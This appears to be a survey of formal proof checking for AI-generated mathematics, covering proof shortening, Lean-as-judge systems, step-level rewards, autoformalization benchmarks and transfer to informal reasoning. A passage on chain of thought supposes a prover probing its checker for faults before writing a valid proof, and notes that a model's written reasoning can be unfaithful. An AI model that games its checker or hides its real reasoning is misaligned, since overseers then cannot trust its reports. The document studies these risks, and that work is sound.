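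### Shorter proofs and simpler languages

Shortening machine-written proofs automatically can reduce their repetition. *LEANPOLISH* (Bourigault, 2026) describes a program that tries shorter tactics wherever a goal closes, removes unused claims and merges near-duplicates. Lean then rechecks the result. The table shows how much one run removed, measured in *tokens* (the short pieces into which a program divides text).

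| Proofs | Who or what wrote them | Tokens removed |
|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | Goedel-Prover-V2 | 19.7% |
| PutnamBench, 19 proofs | Goedel-Prover-V2 | 6.1% |
| Goedel-Workbook | Goedel-Prover-V2 | 5.5% |
| Putnam 2025 | AxiomProver | 1.3% |
| A sample of Mathlib | People | 0.27% |

Running LeanPolish repeatedly until nothing changed raised the miniF2F figure to 27.5%. The gap between Goedel-Prover-V2 and Mathlib suggests that the model's proofs contain far more unnecessary material. But part of the gap may arise because LeanPolish usually does not substitute general automation for a tactic that cites a lemma by name, and human-written proofs cite many lemmas this way.

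About half of the accepted edits delete material that does nothing, which almost certainly makes a proof easier to follow. Replacing tactics is less clearly an improvement. `omega` would shorten the explicit proof about 6a + 9b from six lines to one, but the proof would no longer show why the statement is true. Bourigault found a milder version of this problem when she trained a language model to make further edits to the AxiomProver proofs. Of the model's 753 accepted edits that used tactics from LeanPolish's list, 526 broke the rule that protects specific tactics, often by replacing an explicit term with automation. Enforcing the rule reduced the total saving from 3.65% to 2.38%.

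Xu and colleagues instead redesigned the proof language. Isar reads like mathematical prose, using words such as "hence", "thus", "also" and "moreover" to refer back to earlier claims. But "also" and "moreover" mean nearly the same in English and do different things in Isar. Their language, MiniLang, removes these words and makes the writer label each claim and cite the labels. A step in its √2 proof reads `HAVE D: "2 dvd m" END WITH C`, which means that claim D, that 2 divides m, follows from claim C. MiniLang has 16 commands, compared with more than 29 in Isar.

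Xu and colleagues presented MiniLang at the programming conference OOPSLA in October 2026. They translated about 85% of a large archive of Isabelle proofs into MiniLang and trained two language models on the result. On PISA, a benchmark of about 3,000 goals from that archive, the better model proved 69.1% at the first attempt and 79.2% within eight. MiniLang raised the first-attempt success rate by up to 29 percentage points over models that wrote Isar without Sledgehammer, and by up to 20 points over those that could use it.

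These measurements concern how well models write proofs. Xu and colleagues dropped features they thought existed only for human readers, so MiniLang could be easier for a model to write and harder for a person to read. But MiniLang's labels show exactly which claims each step uses, while Isar often leaves this to the context. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) adds that some MiniLang commands correspond to familiar pen-and-paper operations, such as unfolding a definition.

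Neither project shows that people find the new proofs easier to read. Bourigault says she measured length and compliance with LeanPolish's rules, not readability. A direct test would give mathematicians original and revised proofs of similar theorems, then ask them to explain each proof's main idea, find where it uses an assumption, or adapt its argument to a new case.

Such a test would also have to control how much the automated provers do between steps. A powerful prover can accept a jump that no reader could follow, even if the claims on either side are in plain English. *A Natural Formalized Proof Language* (Xie, Hui and Cao, 2024) presents a language with sentences such as "We use the definition of limit to show that", followed by a formula. For teaching, users can replace its strong automated solvers with weaker ones that accept only steps a person would find reasonable. They can also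 disable theorems that students haven't reached yet.

### Proofs that nobody has read

Several checkers certified the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis within days, but its author, Levent Alpöge, could not fully explain it. He admits in Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof in that state. James Maynard of the University of Oxford was almost certain it was correct, but said mathematicians had really wanted to know why the hypothesis was true.

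This objection is serious because hardly anyone had doubted the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians hoped that a proof would bring new methods, and they cannot use any methods in a certificate until someone understands the code. Jordan Ellenberg of the University of Wisconsin–Madison takes the objection furthest in HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ*, a Japanese report on interviews that predate Alpöge's announcement. He personally would not regard a 20-billion-token Lean proof that nobody could read as a proof of the hypothesis.

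Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, argued in the same interviews that a certified proof would be a major achievement even if nobody understood it at first. Researchers could then divide it up and study one part at a time. According to the mathematician Ken Ono, hundreds or even thousands of papers assume that the Riemann Hypothesis is true, and their conclusions require only that it be true. Buzzard told Live Science that some papers have 20 authors who each understand their own part, while nobody understands the whole.

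Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago also defended Alpöge, although he teaches his students that understanding is the goal. He compared the proof to a book Alpöge had found in a library of every possible book, and wrote that work on the hypothesis could now begin.

The two sides disagree more about whether an explanation will follow than about what Lean has established. The Four Colour Theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map, is a discouraging precedent. Mathematicians proved it in 1976 by having a computer check thousands of cases. They have since simplified the proof, but Tao says there is still no conceptually clear one. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto distinguishes between a proof that is hard to understand because it is poorly explained and one that is too complex to read in a lifetime. Mathematicians could work through the first kind, perhaps with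 help from AI, but the second would offer little beyond added confidence in the theorem.

There are some signs that the Riemann proof is badly explained rather than impossibly complex. Alpöge has said that the code "is full of garbage". In his announcement, which thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he expects others to simplify the argument massively, and he describes the idea behind it in a few sentences. The repetition in the Fermat code also suggests that line count is a poor measure of mathematical complexity. But Alpöge's impressions are early, and he doesn't fully understand his own proof. In December 2026, IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* reported that no academic journal had yet published a complete account for human readers.

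### The reasoning before the proof

A model usually writes out its reasoning in ordinary language, called a *chain of thought*, before or between its attempts at a formal proof. It can be far easier to read than the Lean code, but no kernel checks it. Anthropic published excerpts from Claude's reasoning during the Fermat project. Claude chose most of them, and Anthropic did not independently verify the mathematics.

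In one excerpt from the last evening, an agent finds a mistake in its own earlier review of a lemma. It had assumed that if multiplying two maps by r gives the same result, the maps must be equal. This can fail, just as it does with the hours on a clock, where doubling 1 gives 2 and doubling 7 gives 14, which is also 2 o'clock. The lemma was false as written, and the agent rechecked its argument only because another agent had objected.

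If nobody had noticed, the agents could have wasted hours trying to prove the lemma, but a sound kernel would never have accepted a proof of it. The kernel doesn't check the chain of thought, so a false claim there can mislead anyone who relies on it as an explanation, even when the final proof is valid.

A model's written reasoning can be correct but unfaithful to the computations behind its decisions. The excerpt looks like a real correction, and the agent decided to report its mistake. But a reader can't tell from the text alone which computations inside the model led to that decision. The finished Lean file doesn't show this either, because many different lines of reasoning could produce the same code.

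Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can ignore the chain of thought, but it matters much more to developers who want to know what a model was trying to do. Tao warns in Live Science that AI systems "will cheat like crazy" to achieve a goal. A prover might first look for a fault in the checker, fail to find one, and then write a valid proof. Every kernel would accept that proof, and nothing in the Lean file would reveal the earlier attempt.

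## Checking reasoning written in ordinary language

Proof assistants can't process ordinary language, but a language model can translate the claims in a chain of thought into logic, and a prover can then test whether each claim follows from earlier ones. The prover may be Lean or a *solver* such as Microsoft's Z3, a program that works out whether a set of logical formulas can all be true at once. The system can show the result to a user, use it to choose between several answers, or turn it into a training reward. The translation may be wrong, and the prover may fail to find a proof that exists.

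### A three-step argument

Suppose a model receives four premises:

1. All whales are mammals.
2. All mammals breathe air.
3. Any animal that breathes air and lives in the sea must come to the surface.
4. Moby is a whale.

The question is whether Moby must come to the surface. The model answers yes, with this argument:

| Step | Claim | Based on | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moby breathes air | Premises 1, 2 and 4 | Yes |
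| 2 | Moby lives in the sea | Premise 4 | No |
| 3 | Moby must come to the surface | Premise 3, steps 1 and 2 | Yes, if step 2 is granted |

To test step 1, the solver takes the premises it relies on, adds the negation of its conclusion, and looks for a situation in which all of these formulas are true:

$$\text{Whale}(m),\quad \forall x\,(\text{Whale}(x)\to\text{Mammal}(x)),\quad \forall x\,(\text{Mammal}(x)\to\text{Air}(x)),\quad \neg\text{Air}(m).$$

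No such situation exists, because the first three formulas imply that Moby, written m, breathes air, so step 1 follows. For step 2, the solver can find a situation in which all four premises hold and Moby lives in an aquarium, so step 2 doesn't follow from the premises. It may well still be true, since nearly all whales live in the sea.

An outcome reward would give this argument full marks because the answer is right. The model could repair the argument by adding a fifth premise, that Moby lives in the sea. Stating the premise would not make it more certain, but readers could see that the answer depends on it.

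### PRoSFI: checking each step

Models trained only on final answers often make leaps like step 2. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (Chen, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a puzzle about a character called Alvaro. The model established that Alvaro was facing adversity and was either staying motivated or pursuing his goals. It then concluded that he had overcome the challenge, which sounds plausible but doesn't follow from the premises.

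Chen and colleagues first asked a 7-billion-parameter model to write a Lean proof after its ordinary-language reasoning. Few of the proofs compiled, and those that did usually consisted of a single general-purpose tactic that had little to do with the reasoning. Their method, PRoSFI (Process Reward over Structured Formal Intermediates), leaves the proofs to a prover. The model reasons in ordinary language and then lists its steps in a fixed format. For step 1 of the whale argument, the entry might be:

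```json
{"id": "s1",
 "dependencies": ["h1", "h2", "h4"],
 "conclusion": "breathes_air Moby",
 "rule": "Universal Instantiation + Modus Ponens"}
```

The entry gives the conclusion in formal notation, the premises or earlier steps behind it, and the logical rule that connects them. Each step may depend on at most four others, which keeps it small. A program turns every entry into a short theorem and passes it to a prover, such as Z3 or one of Lean's automated tactics. The response then earns one of four rewards:

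| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct answer, and the prover verifies every step | 1.0 |
| Correct answer, but at least one step fails | 0.3 |
| Wrong answer in the correct format | 0.1 |
| Anything else | 0 |

The whale argument would earn 0.3. Although Chen and colleagues call this a process reward, it is a single number for the whole response, so training treats the valid step 1 and the faulty step 2 alike.

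Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, on 769 problems from ProverQA, which contains computer-generated logic puzzles written in both English and formal notation. They trained another copy with a reward for the final answer only. The table lists accuracy separately from *soundness*, the share of responses with both a correct answer and valid reasoning.

| Test problems | Reward | Accuracy | Soundness |
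|---|---|---|---|
| ProverQA, hard | Answer only | 91.3% | 22.0% |
| ProverQA, hard | PRoSFI | 93.0% | 76.1% |
| ProverQA, extra hard | Answer only | 87.0% | 11.9% |
| ProverQA, extra hard | PRoSFI | 91.9% | 56.1% |
| Knights and Knaves, eight characters | Answer only | 94.3% | 47.9% |
| Knights and Knaves, eight characters | PRoSFI | 97.4% | 80.9% |

In Knights and Knaves puzzles, each character either always tells the truth or always lies, and the task is to work out which ones lie. Chen and colleagues trained separate models for these puzzles, using examples with three to seven characters.

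On the hard ProverQA problems, the two models were almost equally accurate, but only about a quarter of the answer-only model's correct answers came with valid reasoning. Chen and colleagues had removed every problem whose answer was "uncertain", so a guess between true and false would be right half the time. Under an answer-only reward, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a proof.

The soundness scores come from another language model, gpt-oss-120b. Chen and colleagues checked its verdicts by hand on ten responses from each ProverQA model. The judge was right about all ten from the answer-only model and slightly too strict on two from the PRoSFI model, so its errors probably don't explain the difference in scores. Five of the ten PRoSFI responses still contained an invalid deduction. A response can also earn the full reward despite a bad inference in its ordinary-language reasoning if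 the model leaves that inference out of the formal list.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prover, because the answer-only model didn't have to list its steps. Writing out each step and its dependencies might itself improve the reasoning. Training a third model to write the same list, but rewarding it only for its answer, would show how much the listing helps.

### PROOF-R1: rewarding steps that support the answer

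Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, give each step its own score. In their method, PROOF-R1, the model lists its steps in much the same format, and Z3 tests each one in the way described for the whale argument. If D is the set of formulas that a step cites and c is its conclusion, Z3 checks whether

$$\Bigl(\bigwedge_{\phi\in D}\phi\Bigr)\wedge\neg c$$

can be true. If it can't, c follows from D, and later steps may cite it. A step that cites an unverified conclusion fails automatically. Step 3 of the whale argument would therefore fail along with step 2.

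A step scores 0 if its format is wrong and 0.1 if its conclusion doesn't follow. It scores 0.3 if the conclusion follows but the step names the wrong rule or makes no progress, for example by repeating an earlier claim. A step that passes every check scores 1.

PROOF-R1 then works backwards from the answer to find the steps that support it. Only these steps receive credit for a correct answer or blame for a wrong one. If the whale argument also included the claim that Moby is a mammal, and no later step cited it, that claim would keep its own score but get no credit for the answer. Before some further adjustments, the training signal for a step is

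$$A=3\,(v-b)+m\,\hat A.$$

Here v is the step's score, and b is the recent average score for steps using the same rule, kept between 0.3 and 0.7. Â measures how the response's answer compares with other responses' answers to the same problem, and m is 1 if the step supports the answer and 0 if it doesn't.

Since b is at most 0.7, a fully verified step gets at least 0.9 from the first term, even if it is irrelevant. This could encourage padding, as rewards for valid tactics can in formal proofs. Response lengths showed no sign of padding, averaging 355 tokens for the trained Qwen2.5-7B and 354 for the original.

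Zhang and colleagues trained four models on ProverQA. They also tested some of the models on FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by people, and ProofWriter, another computer-generated set. The table shows results before and after training.

| Model and test | Accuracy | Steps that follow | Steps that fit the named rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ProverQA | 46.3% → 54.0% | 50.1% → 54.7% | 9.2% → 23.0% |
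| GLM-Z1-9B, ProverQA | 71.8% → 89.3% | 82.6% → 95.0% | 52.5% → 87.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, FOLIO | 88.9% → 90.9% | 64.5% → 82.6% | 38.9% → 59.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, ProofWriter | 80.9% → 94.9% | 77.1% → 97.6% | 51.8% → 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FOLIO | 49.7% → 62.8% | 69.0% → 69.3% | 15.0% → 28.5% |

The FOLIO test had only 51 problems, with three responses to each, so Qwen3-8B's gain in accuracy amounts to three more correct responses out of 153. Its steps improved much more than its answers. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on FOLIO rose by 13 points, but the share of its steps that followed logically hardly changed.

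On ProverQA, PROOF-R1 with Qwen2.5-7B was 3.2 points more accurate than the best competing method, and the share of its steps that fitted the named rule was 10.8 points higher. With Qwen3-8B, two systems that needed no training were slightly more accurate than PROOF-R1, but they used roughly eight and ten times as many tokens. Zhang and colleagues also compared PROOF-R1 with PRoSFI, but they had to reimplement PRoSFI and tested it in a different set-up, so their scores aren't comparable with those Chen and colleagues reported.

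The per-step figures also overstate how reliable the proofs are, because one bad step makes a proof invalid. After training, 70% of Qwen2.5-7B's steps on ProverQA followed from what they cited. If errors were independent, every step in a five-step proof would follow about 17% of the time.

Both parts of the method seem to help. On the hard ProverQA problems, Qwen2.5-7B reached 44.9% accuracy with the full method, 41.4% when every step shared credit for the answer, and 37.9% without the step checks.

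The solver, Z3, is unlikely to be the weak point. Zhang and colleagues rechecked some 31,000 steps with three other programs, including Isabelle, and none of the results contradicted Z3's. Translation from English into formal notation is a bigger concern, and neither PRoSFI nor PROOF-R1 has tested it fully, because both experiments supplied the premises in formal notation alongside the English. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee for a verified proof assumes that the formulas are faithful to the English and that the premises are consistent. They also acknowledge that they tested only English problems with a clear deductive structure, which leave out much of the ambiguity and background knowledge in ordinary language.

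### Lean as a judge among answers

For mathematical problems, a system can check the final answer without checking the steps that led to it. It samples several answers, translates the problem and each answer into a formal statement, and tries to prove each statement. If the translation is faithful, only the correct answer has a proof.

Failing to find a proof is much weaker evidence than finding one. The answer may be wrong, but the translation could also be faulty, or the proof too hard for the prover. Suppose half of the candidate answers are correct, and the prover finds a proof for 40% of the correct ones and, because of bad translations, for 2% of the wrong ones. An answer with a proof is then about 95% likely to be correct, while an answer without one still has a 38% chance of being correct. To rule an answer out, the prover would have to prove the negation of a faithful translation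 of it.

When Lean has proved none of the candidate answers, a common fallback is to choose the most frequent one. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes a more cautious system, which checks whether the rest of the formal record covers enough of the reasoning to support an answer. This draws on work in which a model accepts fewer answers to lower its error rate. Any guarantee about that rate depends on assumptions about the problems, such as that new ones resemble those used for calibration.

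The distinction between "unproved" and "wrong" also matters in training. *JURY-RL* (2026) presents a method for training on problems without known answers. The model answers each problem several times, and the most common answer becomes the candidate. If Lean verifies the candidate, the responses that gave it are rewarded. If the check is inconclusive, the method doesn't reward the majority, because that would reinforce a common mistake. It uses a substitute reward that averages zero, so training can continue without treating the unproved answer as correct. *JURY-RL* reports results comparable to those from training with known answers.

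Checking each candidate answer separately takes a lot of computation. Earlier systems such as FANS (2025) translated the problem again for each answer. The method in *Formalize Once, Edit the Rest* (2026) keeps the first translation that compiles and, where possible, replaces only the answer in it to check the other candidates. But the prover still has to attempt each statement separately.

In *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a prover to handle all the candidate answers in one attempt. The prover receives a statement with a gap where the answer belongs, writes a single proof, and lists the answers for which it predicts the proof will work. Lean then tests those answers.

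The experiments used 630 competition-style problems. When a very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, generated the candidate answers, the most common answer was correct 52.9% of the time. Trying to prove each candidate separately, with the most common answer as a fallback, raised accuracy to 55.6%, and the joint method raised it to 59.8%. Across the tests, the joint method proved as many correct answers as separate attempts did, using about a sixth of the tokens.

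The prover may also suggest an answer that isn't among the candidates, but only if all the candidates are integers or decimals. Without this restriction, the prover could "solve" x² = 4 by answering "the set of all x for which x² = 4", which Lean would accept.

### When Lean accepts two answers

The joint method can also expose bad translations. If a problem has only one answer and Lean accepts proofs for two, the formal statement must be wrong. One of Lin and colleagues' problems asks how many children can share 12 candies if each gets four. The answer is three, but the translation left out the condition that each child gets four and required only a number that divides 12, so Lean accepted proofs for both 3 and 6.

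This test flagged 6.1% of the statements written by three openly available translation models. In the main experiment, Lean accepted at least one answer for 46% of the statements and two or more for 5.4%, so at least 12% of the statements with an accepted answer were mistranslated. The true share is probably higher, since a wrong translation may have only one provable answer. For example, if the candy problem became "which number times three is 12?", Lean would accept only 4, and the test would not flag the mistranslation. The test flagged only 1.8% of the translations by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but this is also a lower bound on the share that were wrong.

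### How accurate translation is

Research mathematics is much harder to translate into Lean than competition problems are. For *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) examined 832 public Lean projects and kept 171 after removing those with incomplete code, mistranslated results or other problems. They gave models the beginning of a Lean file and a passage from the corresponding paper, and asked for the next definition, theorem statement or proof. The 645 test tasks came from 27 projects they had kept out of training.

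Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B on examples from other projects raised the share of proofs it completed from 11.2% to 20.4%. For proofs, the model received the correct statement, so Lean could check whether it had succeeded. For the 250 theorem statements, GPT-5.6 Sol judged whether each one matched the paper and whether it matched the project's own statement.

| Model | Statement compiles | Matches the paper | Matches the project |
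|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 74.4% | 36.0% | 30.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B after fine-tuning | 70.0% | 35.6% | 39.2% |
| Goedel-Prover-32B | 78.4% | 30.4% | 28.8% |

Goedel-Prover-32B wrote the most statements that compiled, but fewer than two-fifths of those matched the paper or the project. Fine-tuning taught Qwen3.8-27B to make the changes that human formalizers make, such as adding an assumption that the paper leaves unstated, but it didn't make the model better at restating the paper.

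These figures probably understate what the best current systems can do, because they are for openly available models that had one attempt and no feedback from Lean. They also depend on a model's judgment. Khaitan and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol could give a statement full marks for matching the paper even when the statement lacked a necessary assumption, which is one reason they preferred comparison with the project.

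Models are much better at turning an informal proof into Lean when the formal statement is already correct. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 341 theorems from 24 advanced mathematical sources. Human experts wrote and audited the formal statements. Each model received a formal statement and the textbook proof, and had to write a Lean proof and any missing definitions and lemmas. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 281 of the 341 tasks (82%) with a limit of $200 per task.

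This success depended on feedback from Lean. On 230 of the simpler tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 163 when it could run code and revise its work, but only six when it had to answer in one attempt without tools. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 148 to three. Lean doesn't flag a mistranslated statement that compiles, so trial and error improves proofs much more than it improves the accuracy of translated statements.

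A completed Lean proof also doesn't show that the textbook proof was correct. In 93% of its successful solutions, GPT-6 Astra used additional lemmas, which could fill gaps in the original argument or be part of a different proof. Checking the original reasoning requires translating each step and preserving how the steps depend on one another. *FaithformBench* (2026) covers this narrower task, with four models' translations of single chain-of-thought steps.

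### Where formal checking stops

Some sentences have more than one correct translation into formal logic. "Every student read a book" may mean that all the students read the same book or that each read a book, possibly a different one. An argument from this sentence to the conclusion that everyone read the same book is valid under the first meaning and invalid under the second. The solver receives only one translation, so its result depends on which one was chosen.

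Ordinary arguments also leave out facts that readers already know, as the whale argument does, so a strict checker will reject many sensible arguments. If the translation model adds the missing facts, more arguments will pass, but the model may also add whatever assumption lets a bad argument pass. Users therefore need to see which premises the model added.

Other premises are claims about the world. Given that a bridge's limit is 40 tonnes, a solver can show that the bridge is strong enough for a 30-tonne lorry, but it can't check that the limit is correct. Value judgments raise a different problem. Suppose someone argues that a hospital should adopt a new booking system because it will shorten waiting times. To be valid, the argument needs another premise, perhaps that the hospital should adopt anything that shortens waiting times. Someone worried about cost or patient privacy could reasonably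 reject that premise.

A valid derivation passes every check even if its premise is false. *Proof of Thought* (Ganguly, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that translates a language model's reasoning into formulas for Z3, and says the system's guarantees depend on the facts and rules it receives. One of the paper's sample rules is that anyone wearing safety gear is safe. Z3 would validly conclude from this rule that a worker in a hard hat is safe, even if the worker is standing under a falling steel beam.

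## Whether practice on formal proofs improves informal reasoning

Each informal argument must be translated before a solver or Lean can check it. It would be more convenient if practice on formal proofs also improved a model's reasoning in ordinary language. Lean rejects proofs that skip a case or rely on an unstated assumption, so a model trained on its feedback might learn to avoid these mistakes in informal arguments too. But the model might equally learn which tactics close which goals, which is useless outside Lean.

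Researchers use *transfer* for three effects. In the first, practice on formal proofs makes a model better at solving informal problems. In the second, Lean checks formal versions of the steps in an informal proof, and a step verifier learns from the results to find errors in proofs written in ordinary language. In the third, informal reasoning helps a model write formal proofs. Each effect needs its own evidence. For example, a prover could improve greatly by planning in English without its English arguments becoming any more reliable. PRoSFI and the PROOF-R1 method of Zhang and colleagues don't fit any of the three, because the model practises informal reasoning itself and a solver only supplies the reward.

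### An experiment that would isolate the effect on reasoning

Suppose a laboratory makes three copies of one base model. The formal copy practises proving theorems in Lean. The informal copy practises on the same theorems in English, with rewards from human graders. The third copy gets no further training. The two practising copies use the same amount of computation, and both then get the same brief training in following instructions, so that neither loses marks for its format. The laboratory tests all three in ordinary language, without Lean, on problems published after it collected its training data.

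Comparing the formal copy with the untrained one shows whether formal practice helps at all, and comparing it with the informal copy shows whether formal practice helps more than informal practice. If the untrained copy scored 50%, the formal copy 55% and the informal copy 58%, formal practice would have improved informal reasoning, but informal practice would have been the better choice. The test should include proofs graded by people as well as final answers, since a habit of rigour could improve a proof without changing the answer. The laboratory should also repeat the training several times to see how much the scores vary by chance.

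Jiang and colleagues ask for similar care in comparing generations of mathematical models, which can differ in training data, prompts, tools, inference budget and exposure to the test problems. No published experiment on Lean training appears to meet all of these conditions, though several meet some.

### Using a Lean prover to answer ordinary questions

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Reason Formally*, took Kimina-Prover-Preview-7B, a model trained to write Lean, and used it to answer ordinary mathematics questions. A Lean theorem needs a claim to prove, and a question doesn't supply one. Their system therefore begins with Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model, which turns each question into the claim that an answer exists. One problem asks for the smallest positive number C such that

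$$\left\|\begin{pmatrix}2&3\\0&-2\end{pmatrix}\mathbf v\right\|\le C\,\|\mathbf v\|$$

for every two-dimensional vector **v**. The reworded problem is to prove that a smallest such C exists. A translation model writes this claim in Lean, and Kimina-Prover receives the Lean statement together with the original question. It reasons in ordinary language before it writes any Lean, and in doing so it works out that C is 4. Qwen3-8B then extracts this answer from the reasoning.

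With 16 attempts per problem, the combined system correctly answered 89.8% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, and 84.3% of 83 problems from the AMC, an American school contest. Qwen3-8B alone scored 85.2% and 79.5%.

These results compare two ways of running existing models rather than two ways of training a model. When Wang and colleagues replaced Kimina-Prover with Qwen3-8B but kept the other stages, the system still scored 88.3% on MATH-500 and 80.7% on the AMC set. Only the remaining difference, about seven problems on MATH-500 and three on the AMC set, can come from using a specialised prover. Even that difference may have another cause, because the two models' training differed in more than the amount of Lean.

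The token limit also favoured the combined system, because each call could produce at most 8,192 tokens and the combined system made several calls per attempt. On the 30 problems that only the combined system had solved, Qwen3-8B failed even with 64 attempts. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the prover has knowledge the general model lacks. But they also report that Qwen3-8B typically got stuck re-examining its reasoning and never gave an answer, a problem that a higher token limit might have fixed.

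The Lean proof contributes little to the answer. The example's Lean statement, as printed, uses Lean's default measure for a pair of numbers, which is the larger of the two. With that measure, the smallest C is √13. The prover's answer of 4 is right for the original question, but it came from the informal reasoning. In another demonstration, Wang and colleagues gave the prover an English problem about the equation 4x³ − 7y³ = 2003 and an unrelated Lean statement that used the formula for a cone's volume. The prover correctly showed in English that the equation has no integer solutions, then tried to connect the equation to the cone's measurements. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not make proper use of Lean's ability to check proofs.

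Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, came closer to a matched comparison by including the informal control that other experiments lack. Using identical data, they trained some models to reason only in ordinary language and others to combine that reasoning with formal checks. After reinforcement learning, the informal version scored 37.0% and the version with formal checks 51.9%, compared with 30.3% for the base model. However, the better model had learned to use a formal tool to check its reasoning as it worked, so the 15-point difference appears to combine any improvement in the model's own reasoning with help from the tool. Testing the same model with the tool switched off would separate the two.

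### Informal scores before and after Lean training

Another approach is to test one model at successive stages of its formal training. Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) did this with DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 in *MathAdv*, using a new benchmark of 321 undergraduate and graduate problems. Besides Lean statements, the benchmark has direct-answer questions, where the answer is a quantity or formula, and multiple-choice questions about which theorem or idea would be most useful. For example, one Lean problem is to prove a formula for the average time a random walk takes to reach one of two boundaries. In the direct-answer version, the model has to give the formula. In the multiple-choice version, it has to choose among five results, and the correct choice is the optional stopping theorem.

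| Model | Lean proofs | Direct answers | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, base model | 1.3% | 25.9% | 53.1% |
| The same after training on example proofs | 9.1% | 32.1% | 32.5% |
| The same after reinforcement learning | 11.3% | 37.0% | 33.9% |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 10.6% | 4.9% | 21.2% |

DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 got better at direct-answer questions as it learned Lean, which we would expect if practice on formal proofs improves informal reasoning. But judging by the reported percentages, there were only 81 such questions, and the number answered correctly rose from 21 to 30. Without a comparison copy trained on informal problems, we can't tell whether formal practice caused the improvement or whether any further mathematical training would have done the same.

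The multiple-choice score fell by about 20 points, which is too much to be chance on nearly 300 questions. The model may have become worse at recognising useful theorems, or only at choosing from a list. Goedel-Prover-SFT, which Lin and colleagues trained from the same base model, scored lower than that base model on both kinds of question. Lean training therefore raised the direct-answer score in one case and lowered it in the other, so its effect must depend on details such as how much ordinary language the training data contains.

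Much larger models show smaller changes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, describe a 560-billion-parameter prover from the Chinese company Meituan, and compare it with the company's earlier general reasoning model on eight informal benchmarks. The prover scored lower on six of them and slightly higher on two:

| Benchmark | General model | Prover |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (school competition) | 99.6% | 97.7% |
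| HMMT 2025 (school competition) | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 78.6% | 77.3% |
| AMO-Bench, English | 61.6% | 62.2% |
| AMO-Bench, Chinese | 56.8% | 57.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 80.5% | 79.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 82.8% | 81.8% |
| OJBench (programming) | 42.2% | 41.8% |

Scores fell by about 0.9 points on average. The LongCat researchers conclude that formal training reduces informal ability somewhat, but they consider the loss acceptable. Formal training alone might have caused a larger loss, because they mixed some of the earlier model's general training data into the prover's to protect its informal reasoning. The earlier model could also already write some Lean, so the table compares more formal training with less, rather than with none. Still, the benchmarks covered the kinds of mathematics on which transfer seemed most likely, and a large amount of extra formal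 practice produced no clear gain on them.

Specialised training can also damage abilities that have little to do with mathematics. In their SGS experiments, Bailey and colleagues used DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B as a conjecturer and as a guide, as well as a prover. Before further tuning, it formatted its output correctly only 51.5% of the time as conjecturer and 54.7% as guide, which they attribute to its reinforcement learning in Lean. A short period of tuning for the guide role raised that role's rate above 99%. This quick recovery suggests that the model had lost the habit of following a format rather than its understanding of mathematics. A study that marks every badly formatted answer as wrong would therefore exaggerate how much reasoning ability a prover has lost. To avoid this, both copies of the model that practise in the ideal experiment need the same training in following instructions.

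Self-play on computer code offers more encouraging evidence, but only by analogy. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a model set itself coding tasks, and a program ran the code to check its answers. The paper reports that the model then did better on mathematics tests. So practice against a mechanical checker can help with a subject the model did not practise. But the answer to a coding task is usually a result, such as a program's output, much as the answer to a competition problem is a number. Lean training rewards a proof in a specialised notation, and that skill may not carry over as well.

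### Using Lean to train a judge of informal proofs

A model that judges informal proofs needs examples with each step labeled correct or incorrect. PRM800K has about 800,000 such labels from human annotators. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) uses labels from Lean instead.

The researchers began with about 17,800 formal statements. For each one, a Claude model wrote a proof in numbered steps, with every step in both ordinary language and Lean. The model received no feedback from Lean, because it would have used it to fix the mistakes the researchers wanted to collect. Lean then checked the formal steps in order. If all of them passed and a second model agreed that the two versions matched, the researchers labeled every informal step correct. Otherwise, they labeled the steps before the first failure correct, and that step and all later ones incorrect.

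The earlier proof that x² + 2x + 2 is positive could fail in Lean for two kinds of reason. The first step could wrongly claim that the expression equals (x + 1)² + 2, which is a mathematical error. Or the informal step could correctly say (x + 1)² + 1 while the matching Lean step contains a typing mistake, in which case the informal step shouldn't get a negative label. The second model identifies which kind of failure occurred and may try once to repair the Lean code. After further filtering, the collection had 10,634 proofs (6,370 correct and 4,264 incorrect), with 152,005 labelled steps.

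### How reliable the Lean labels are

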